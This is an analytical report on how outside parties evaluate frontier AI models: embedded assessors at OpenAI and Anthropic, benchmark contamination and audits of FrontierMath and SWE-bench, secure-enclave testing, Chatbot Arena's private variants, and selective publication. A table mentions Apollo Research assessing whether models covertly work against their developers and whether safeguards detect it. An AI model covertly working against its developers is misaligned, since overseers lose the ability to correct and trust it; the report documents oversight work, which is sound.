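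Six people may still be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expected METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Suzu Labs sells security services, but the Hugging Face investigation suggests that his concern is justified.

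OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. The table combines the company's plans with terms that the assessors and the press reported.

| Assessor | Subject | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
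| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The details about Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes Goodfire's intended audience.

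Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of the "employee-level access" Altman had promised. Apollo's terms support his argument, since they let OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind its conclusions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

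The rule on conversations is more restrictive. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. Suppose an engineer told an assessor that Marlow had run its biology test twice and reported only the better result. If Marlow refused to confirm this and the assessor could not find the records, the assessor could report the refusal but not the second test. The rule prevents an assessor from publishing a rumour or a misunderstanding as fact, but it also protects a company that keeps poor records.

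OpenAI also limits whom Apollo can talk to. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's Slack. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

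A dispute over dismissals at OpenAI could make employees cautious even with approved assessors. The company fired three people that autumn, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but employees who believe the dismissed staff may stay silent either way.

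### Payment, approval and the right to walk away

Developers' control over access is a more serious problem than payment, at least for METR. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and free use of their models. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can operate without fees from developers. But it can't review an unreleased model or an unredacted report without the developer's permission.

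Accenture's position is different, because it could lose both the evaluation fee and other business if it displeased Anthropic. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company. Their joint business is hard to reconcile with the purpose of that rule, even if the rule doesn't cover embedded evaluators.

METR's record with Anthropic is the best reply to worries about goodwill. METR called the company's evidence inadequate in May, and Anthropic gave it better access in October. METR then published an awkward finding about the speed of Anthropic's work while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. But METR had agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions in both the pilot and the May review, and a finding that a model was too dangerous to release would test the company's goodwill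 much more severely.

Developers also have good reason to limit access, since every outside reader is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Having readers use company laptops and work on site reduces that risk without giving the developer control over their conclusions.

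A right to withdraw in secret is harder to defend. In METR's pilot with several developers in early 2026, any company could leave without public notice before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact that information, and METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. The option to withdraw secretly probably made it easier to recruit companies to an untested exercise. Now that Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly announced their evaluators, they could agree with them that either side must disclose if an assessment ends early, and that the evaluator may explain why.

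## Tests kept secret from the developers they measure

METR can read a developer's unredacted report only if the developer lets it. With secret tests, it is the tester who withholds the questions, and the developer gets a score it can't fully check. The secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to catch, and audits in 2026 found many of them in three well-known tests.

### How questions get into training data

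Researchers call a test contaminated when a model's training data included its questions or answers. Suppose Tern can do 46 of the tester's 100 hacking tasks, and Marlow trains the next version on 20 of the 100, picked at random. If the new version is no better at hacking but has memorised those 20, its expected score is 20 + 0.46 × 80, or about 57, and the tester would wrongly report that it had improved.

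Marlow could train on test questions without meaning to, because developers collect training text from all over the internet, including tests that people have posted there. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Double Blind Evals* that a developer's promise not to store a tester's questions can also fail by accident. They cited research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models.

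OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence of memorisation. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Google's model did this for one problem when given only its ID. OpenAI published examples but did not count the affected problems, so it is unclear how far memorisation had raised the scores.

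OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. One could be passed only by adding an "edit_only" setting, which was not in the instructions. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software. A fair problem would not have revealed this, because a model could have solved it through skill alone.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

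FrontierMath was meant to avoid contamination. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, paid mathematicians to write hundreds of new problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. It published only a few samples. When Epoch announced the test in November 2024, the best models solved about 2 per cent of the problems. The next month OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, had scored 25 per cent.

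It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test and could read most of it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Epoch then named OpenAI as its sponsor but did not explain who owned the problems or could read them.

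Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Critics argued that the mathematicians should have been able to decide whether they wanted their work to help a company improve its models. Epoch's contract had allowed it to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company. Rival developers had a different reason to complain. Epoch could not show them the problems without OpenAI's written permission, so Anthropic and Google could not study exactly where their models went wrong, as OpenAI could.

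Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the organisation had made mistakes and should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said in January 2025 that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development, and had downloaded the problems only long after it had fixed the training data.

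No public evidence contradicts him, but outsiders can't check his account, and a verbal promise is hard to enforce. A ban on training also doesn't stop a developer from testing several versions of a model on the problems and keeping the one that does best. This raises the score even if none of the versions trained on the problems.

Epoch's main remedy was the set of 50. OpenAI would receive those problems but not their solutions, so Epoch could compare a model's score on them with its score on the other 250. This would catch a model that had memorised most of the answers, but not one with a modest advantage. For a model that scores about 25 per cent, the gap between the two sets would have to be about 13 percentage points to be unlikely to arise by chance. OpenAI, which had the problem statements, could also have hired mathematicians to solve the 50 problems.

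Secrecy also made a later disagreement harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller model, solved 32 per cent of FrontierMath, while Epoch measured 11 per cent. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, attributed the gap to much longer reasoning than ordinary users could get from the model, which would not involve contamination. This explanation appeared in the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The essayist found that o3-mini did worse on school competition problems requiring proofs than he had in ninth grade. He could not tell what a score of 32 or even 60 per cent meant, because he could not see what kind of problems the model had solved.

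### What the audits found

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It planned a thorough human review and released a corrected test on 12 June. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42 per cent in all, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The 50 hardest problems had errors about as often as the rest.

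Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reported that scores rose but the ranking of models stayed much the same. This is expected when a test marks correct answers wrong, because the error lowers the score of every model that could have solved the problem, which distorts the scores more than the ranking.

Publishing a question doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. FrontierMath's first public sample contained a formula that made no sense, and it stayed online for four months before the essay's author, who had found the mistake in five minutes, reported it. The mathematician who wrote the problem thanked him and corrected it, but thought "nonsense" was too strong a word, because models seemed to have understood what he meant.

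SWE-bench Verified became public in August 2024. To screen out bad problems, three software experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates before OpenAI chose 500. In 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found material faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems.

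The faults mostly involved the hidden tests that decide whether a model's code works. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function named "get_annotation", a name the instructions did not mention. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the instructions.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to these 138 problems, which were not a random sample. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably, and some of those may have tests that accept bad code. If the 82 can't be solved fairly, the highest score a model could fairly reach would be about 84 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent, which helps explain why progress had slowed.

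OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents examined these under the supervision of a researcher, who judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4 per cent of the 731. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

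Broken tasks can raise a model's score as well as lower it. The best model passed 80.3 per cent of SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete code could pass.

OpenAI stood to benefit from these findings, because a faulty test makes its models look less capable than they are. But it also published evidence of contamination in its own model, and outsiders can look up the test problems it criticised. OpenAI could do these audits because it could read the tests. Only the tester and whoever it lets in can audit a fully secret test.

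### A classified benchmark with faulty tasks

Developers have no right to inspect the US government's classified hacking benchmark, which determines whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. Its tasks may be better than those in SWE-bench, which were taken from old software projects rather than written as test questions. But they could still contain errors, as many FrontierMath problems did, even though mathematicians wrote those specifically for the test.

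Suppose again that the benchmark has 100 tasks and the threshold is 40. Tern can break into 46 of the targets, but the scoring program rejects working attacks on 16 tasks scattered at random. Tern's expected score falls to 0.84 × 46, or about 39. It would escape the review despite being capable enough to be covered, and Marlow would have no reason to complain even if it knew about the scoring errors.

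The scoring could also be too generous. If it counted ten attacks that only crashed the target as successful break-ins, a model that should have scored 36 would score 46, and Marlow might face a 30-day review without knowing why. Marlow could ask for an explanation, but officials who had not noticed the fault could not give a useful one.

These mistakes affect a threshold more than a ranking. FrontierMath's errors left the order of models roughly intact, but they would have mattered a great deal to a rule covering any model that scored above, say, 50 per cent. Officials who plan to rely on a fixed score have more reason to audit their test than researchers who only want to know which model is best.

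### Sample questions and sealed sets

The simplest remedy is to publish some of the questions. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released 1,200 practice prompts for AILuminate, a safety test with more than 24,000 prompts. Epoch has made 12 FrontierMath problems public. Developers can use these samples to learn a test's format and find faults in its general method, such as a scoring program that rejects correct answers because of their layout.

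Samples are much less useful for finding faults in individual questions. If 5 per cent of a test's questions were faulty, 12 random samples would have a 54 per cent chance of including none of them. Testers are also likely to choose the sample questions carefully and check them more closely than the rest. Attackers could learn something even from a sample of a hacking test, though the government could limit the sample to software flaws that suppliers have already repaired.

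Another approach is to keep a set of questions secret until every model has been tested, then publish it. Glazer doubted whether FrontierMath's secrecy was worth the trouble and suggested collecting 30 new problems a month, testing all the models on them immediately and then releasing them. Before the test, Epoch could publish a digital fingerprint of the set, a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. Readers could then confirm that the published questions were the ones used in the test.

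The fingerprint can't show that the questions are good, and readers can find mistakes only after the scores are published. Monthly sets would also be small. A model that solved 15 of 30 problems could have a true success rate anywhere from about 33 to 67 per cent, and difficulty might vary from month to month. The tester would have to keep paying experts for new questions. The NSA could not publish a set that described unrepaired flaws in hospital software without putting the hospitals at risk.

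A mathematics test can do without secret answers. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 questions that no mathematician had settled as of August 2026, so there were no answers to leak. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. But the questions are so hard that a low score reveals little about how well a model does easier mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, with a budget of $300 per problem. Few subjects have a checker as dependable as Lean, and even in mathematics somebody has to translate each question into Lean correctly.

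### Auditors and appeals

An independent auditor could read the secret questions and report how many were faulty without publishing the questions. Such an audit can take a lot of work. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, which meant at least 828 reviews for little more than a quarter of the test. Three reviewers per problem had not been enough in an earlier review. For the classified benchmark, the auditors would also need security clearances and hacking expertise, and they should not be the people who wrote the tasks.

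AI can do some of the checking, as it did for Epoch and OpenAI. But a tester who asks a company's model to check secret questions has to send the questions to that company, unless the model runs on the tester's own computers. The NSA could run a company's model inside a classified network, which the US testing agreements allow for. Otherwise, an open-weight model would be safer, though perhaps worse at spotting errors.

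An audit protects the public from a bad test only if the auditor is competent and honest, and the developer still has to trust the auditor's findings. Each auditor is also another person who could leak the questions.

An appeal would let the developer challenge individual results. The tester could give Marlow a general description of each task and the result, and a neutral engineer could compare the disputed attempts with the scoring rules. An appeal should easily catch faults like the demand for a function called "get_annotation", since an engineer could see that the rejected code worked.

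But Marlow would appeal only when it stood to gain. Suppose the tester wrongly passed Tern on eight hacking tasks and wrongly failed it on eight others. The errors cancel out, so Tern's score of 46 is right. If Marlow wanted to stay below the threshold of 40, it would challenge only the eight false passes. If it won every challenge, Tern's score would fall to 38, which is too low. To avoid this, the tester should respond to a successful appeal by checking a random selection of other passes and failures, and rescoring every model on any task it changes. Repeated appeals would also gradually reveal the test, so the tester would have to retire tasks it had discussed in detail.

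### Secure enclaves

Samples, audits and appeals all give somebody extra access to the questions. A secure enclave is meant to let a test run without either side seeing the other's secret. It is a protected part of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the company that owns the machine shouldn't be able to read it.

If Marlow and the tester used an enclave, they would first agree on the software to run in it. The chip would then produce a signed fingerprint of the software running inside the enclave, and each side would check that it matched the version they had approved. Marlow would send in Tern and the tester would send in its 100 tasks, both encrypted. The enclave would run the test, send the results to the agreed recipients, and shut down.

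OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for working with private data, tried secure enclaves for AI evaluation in 2024 with staff from Britain's AISI and Anthropic. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues reported in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing time. The trial left the model's design visible to AISI. It also did not settle whether someone could infer secrets from the timing of messages between chips on a larger system.

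The first trial with real secrets followed in August 2026, when Google let two outside testers evaluate Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used AILuminate prompts that no model had processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts for eliciting harmful content relevant to Singapore. Neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) noted that only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its test.

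Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, wrote on Google's behalf that the method eliminates the old choice between exposing the questions and exposing the model. In the more cautious technical paper, Trask and colleagues explained that an enclave is secure as long as the owner of the computer and the maker of the chip don't collude. In this trial Google owned both the computers and the model, and its services signed and verified the fingerprint of the software. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect the proprietary parts of Gemini's code to confirm that none of it would copy the prompts. The trial made an accidental leak much less likely, but the testers still had to trust Google. A tester worried about deliberate cheating would want a different company to supply the computers and verify the software.

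The most capable models would be harder to test this way, because they need many graphics chips working together and this test ran on only one. A hacking test also needs a network of targets for the model to attack, and if those targets were outside the enclave, their owner could watch what the model did. Enclaves slow computing by under 5 per cent, so speed is less of a problem. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews took up most of the effort.

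ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* reported that CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined to develop tests that keep data confidential. An enclave could let AISI use its private hacking tasks on an American model without showing them to the developer. But it wouldn't give AISI a right to access the model. And if the scoring program rejected a successful attack, the enclave would hide that mistake from the developer.

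It also can't remove questions that a model has already learned. To find them, a tester would have to search the developer's training data, which companies guard closely. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a trial of this kind with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory. Outsiders looked for harmful material in a private training set without EleutherAI having to reveal it. With a similar arrangement, a tester could check whether any of its 100 tasks were in Tern's training data. The tester might miss a reworded task, and would have to rely on Marlow to supply all the data.

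## Publishing only the best results: a leaderboard, drug trials and the meaning of silence

Even a sound test with secret questions can mislead if a developer runs it many times and publishes only the best score. This is selective disclosure, where the decision to release a result depends on what the result shows. Researchers have measured its effect on a public ranking of chatbots and, much more precisely, on trials of antidepressants.

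### Twenty-seven private variants

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that it beats model j with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). The published scores put these strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings. A model with a 20-point lead over another is expected to win about 53 per cent of the votes between them.

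*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a developer could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how each scored, and choose which to release. The rejected versions never appeared in the ranking. Among the private variants tested between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 from Meta, which was about to launch its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. The start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

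These counts are approximate because the researchers identified each variant's developer by asking the model who had made it, and models sometimes get this wrong. The three months fell just before Meta's launch, so other companies may have tested as many variants before theirs. A revised abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, listed by the NeurIPS conference, attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

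Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began investigating when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer contests than commercial rivals.

### How much the best of many adds

Suppose Marlow enters ten equally good versions of Tern, each with a true score of 1,200. Because a limited number of people vote on each version, the measured scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high, and the highest of 27 would be about 20 points too high. If Marlow published only the highest score, it would rise in the ranking without having improved Tern.

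| Equally good variants tested | Average gain if the random error is 10 points | Average gain if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution.

An error of 10 points is realistic for a model with few votes. Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena that the two entries were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11.

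LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the two margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, because with errors of this size, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more in over a quarter of such experiments. But a developer that can see both scores and keep the higher one benefits from that noise.

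The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. The researchers report simulated gains of roughly 100 points for ten variants in one passage and roughly 50 points for 20 variants in another. These gains require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points respectively. LMArena objected that the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily, and calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That figure matches the right-hand column of the table, so it is plausible for variants that are equally good.

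In practice, variants differ. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, their lowest and highest scores were 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between. Suppose the real differences between ten variants and the random errors in their scores both have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best variant would then score about 22 points above the average, of which about 11 would be real. This supports LMArena's argument, reported by The Decoder, that testing before release helps developers find the version people prefer. But a rival that entered only one version would not have the same chance to find its best one.

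LMArena's other defence is that the bias fades as new people vote. If Tern's winning variant gained 20 points by luck in its first 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes after release would cut the excess to about 10 points, and 27,000 more would cut it to 2. However, LMArena used to announce a model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, including votes cast before release. So the bias was largest on the day a new model entered the ranking, when customers and journalists were most likely to look.

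### Unequal access to the data

Developers also get data from Chatbot Arena, because the site sends users' questions to their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9 per cent between them. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent. The figures differ mostly because the two sides defined "open" differently. The researchers separately counted models with downloadable weights but other restrictions, at 29.7 per cent. Adding the two groups gives 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure.

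A developer that runs its own model sees every question LMArena sends to the model. If a third party hosts the model, the developer may have to ask LMArena for the data and can get only 20 per cent of it. Private variants also bring in more questions. Cohere's share rose from 5.9 per cent with one variant to 19.4 per cent with three.

This data is useful for training because some questions recur. Of the questions that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January. The researchers trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared each with a Meta model on 500 difficult questions from the site. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of the comparisons, while the copy trained on 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent. The latter did slightly worse on a general knowledge test, so its improvement on Arena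 questions did not carry over to that test.

LMArena pointed out that an AI model, not human voters, had judged these answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style questions, but it doesn't show how many places a developer would gain in the ranking.

The researchers also found that LMArena had stopped showing users 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. It had dropped 80 per cent of proprietary models and 88 to 89 per cent of the others, a fairly small difference. The lack of notice was a bigger problem, because the ranking compares many models only through shared opponents. If users start asking harder questions after a model is removed, its old results may no longer be comparable with those of newer models.

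### LMArena's new rules

LMArena denied that it had a secret policy or favoured large companies. It had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and it said any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine variants for Cohere in early 2025. But Singh and colleagues suspected that many developers did not know about the rules. If so, the rules favoured the companies that did.

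LMArena's policy, updated on 8 September 2025, explicitly allows all developers to test multiple variants before release. LMArena now keeps a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods. If people voted on a model before its release, its score stays marked as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. This rule is broader than LMArena's original promise, which covered only cases where a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. But the policy requires only "enough" fresh votes, whereas the promise specified 2,000.

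The policy doesn't adopt the researchers' main proposals. They wanted LMArena to publish every variant's score and to limit the number of variants, suggesting a maximum of three at a time. They also wanted developers to disclose how many variants they had tested. LMArena still gives the results for unreleased models only to the developer. In its first reply to the study, it stressed that it publishes only the score of the model the developer releases. The blogger Simon Willison complained that this reply skipped over the paper's point. He was right, because the developer sees all the scores before deciding which model to release.

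Publishing the number of variants would be the easiest of these reforms, since LMArena already knows it. Readers who knew that Tern was the best of 27 could roughly allow for luck without seeing the other 26 scores, and Marlow would not have to reveal anything about the versions it rejected.

### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of the variants that Meta and Google rejected, so they could only estimate the effect of leaving them out. In medicine, researchers can directly measure the effect of leaving out results. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register the trials it plans to rely on with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and say in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It must then submit the results of that planned analysis and the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians analyse themselves.

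*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the trial results published in medical journals. The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
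| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 positive results out of 51, or 94 per cent. In the FDA's files, 38 of the 74 trials were positive, or 51 per cent.

The drugs also looked more effective than they were. Researchers measure a drug's effect as the difference in average score between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32 per cent higher. For individual drugs, the effect in the journals was 11 to 69 per cent higher.

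Unpublished trials explain only part of this. According to the FDA's data, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the average by about 0.06, from 0.31 to 0.37. The other 0.04 came from how the journals reported the trials they published. Eleven articles highlighted a favourable result other than the one the company had told the FDA it would measure, and nine of these left out the planned result altogether.

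Turner and colleagues combined the trials of each drug and found that all 12 drugs still worked better than a placebo. They could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. They also ignored articles that covered several trials, so some of the trials they counted as unpublished had probably been reported in those articles.

The FDA's full file contains three things that journal readers lack: a list of all the trials, the result each company had planned to measure, and the data needed to check the calculation. Without the list, nobody would know that 23 trials were missing, and the 11 altered trials would look like ordinary successes if the plans were not on file. The public could not easily see all of this file. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team used reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

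### Did registration help?

Medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered publicly in advance, and a 2007 US law made public registration compulsory for many trials. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA had approved since 2008. The share of negative trials reported honestly had risen from 11 to 47 per cent, and the inflation of the average effect had halved from 0.10 to 0.05. Relative inflation fell less, from 32 to about 21 per cent, because the newer drugs also had weaker effects.

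The study's list of 30 trials contains stronger evidence for registration. Twenty-two have a number in a public registry, and all 22 appeared in a journal in some form, although two appeared only in a combined analysis that made them look positive. Of the eight without a number, six were never published, and all six were negative. This is what one would expect if companies find it harder to hide a trial when the public can see that they started it. It doesn't prove that registration caused the difference, since five of the six unpublished trials concerned a single drug and some may date from before public registration was routine.

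Registration has not solved the problem. Turner and colleagues noted that the US government had not collected more than $5 billion in potential fines for unreported results, and that journals still published many trials that researchers had registered late or not at all. Published articles can also mislead in ways that these counts don't capture. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covered 105 antidepressant trials, found five negative trials whose articles reported the main result correctly but claimed in the abstract that the treatment was effective.

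### How far AI tests resemble drug trials

The 32 per cent figure does not apply to AI, because a model changes constantly during development, whereas a drug stays the same from one trial to the next. If Marlow tests Tern in March, finds a weakness and fixes it, leaving out the March score withholds no evidence about the version on sale in May. Publishing only the best score would matter much more if Marlow had tested ten nearly identical versions in May, because readers would need the nine lower scores to judge how much of the best one was luck.

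AI tests are also much faster and cheaper to run. A drug trial takes months and needs hundreds of patients, so a company can't repeat it 27 times and pick the best result. Marlow could run some tests 27 times in an afternoon. Developers therefore have far more opportunity to select results, although an outsider with access to the model can also repeat the test cheaply.

Another difference is that everyone agrees an antidepressant should work, but people disagree about whether a high hacking score is good. Marlow might want to show a high score to security companies but not to a regulator, so it could publish its highest result in an advertisement and its lowest in a risk report.

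The biggest gap is in the evidence, because nobody appears to have compared a complete record of AI developers' safety tests with what they published, and no public body is known to hold such a record. The European Commission can demand test results, but its AI Office normally gets a developer's Model Report around the time of release, whereas the FDA has a drug trial's plan before the trial starts. So although outsiders know that selective disclosure could distort AI safety results, they have no measure of how often it does.

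### What silence reveals

An assessor who doesn't have all the results has to decide what to infer from the missing ones. Suppose Tern's safety score is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better. The assessor knows that Marlow has the score. Marlow can keep it secret but can't lie about it.

If the assessor assumed that silent developers scored 0.5 on average, every developer that scored above 0.5 would publish. Those still silent would average 0.25, so the assessor would lower the estimate to match, and developers that scored above 0.25 would publish too. The estimate would then fall to 0.125, and so on, until only a developer with a score of 0 had no reason to publish.

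Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed it in 1981. In one example, Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* showed that buyers will assume that anything a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable. In the classical version of the argument, the sender "voluntarily discloses all of her information" (*From Design to Disclosure*, 2024). If AI developers did this, governments would not need disclosure laws.

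The argument holds only if the assessor draws the right conclusion from silence. If the assessor always treated silence as a score of 0.5, anyone who scored lower would stay silent. Everyone must also agree on which scores are good, and people disagree about that for hacking.

Disclosure costs are another reason unravelling may fail, according to *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023). Suppose publishing would reveal a trade secret worth 0.1 on the same scale as the scores. A developer with a score of 0.2 would then get 0.1 from publishing, which equals the average of the scores between 0 and 0.2, so every developer below 0.2 would stay silent. If the assessor can't tell how much the secret is worth, a developer with a poor score can claim to be protecting a valuable one. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) modelled costs that only the sender knows exactly. They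 found that disclosure increases as these costs fall, and that costs don't always prevent full disclosure.

### When nobody knows whether a test took place

AI developers most often fail to meet the condition that the assessor knows a score exists. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. His explanation, as *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises it, is that managers may have no evidence and can't prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have no evidence.

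Suppose there is a probability q that Marlow has tested Tern. If it has a score above some threshold t, it publishes. If the score is below t, or there is no score, it stays silent. The assessor's estimate for a silent developer is an average of two groups. Developers with no result have an expected score of 1/2, and those hiding a result have an average score of t/2. At the threshold, Marlow gains nothing by either choice, so the estimate must equal t:

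t = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

Solving this gives t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q))/q.

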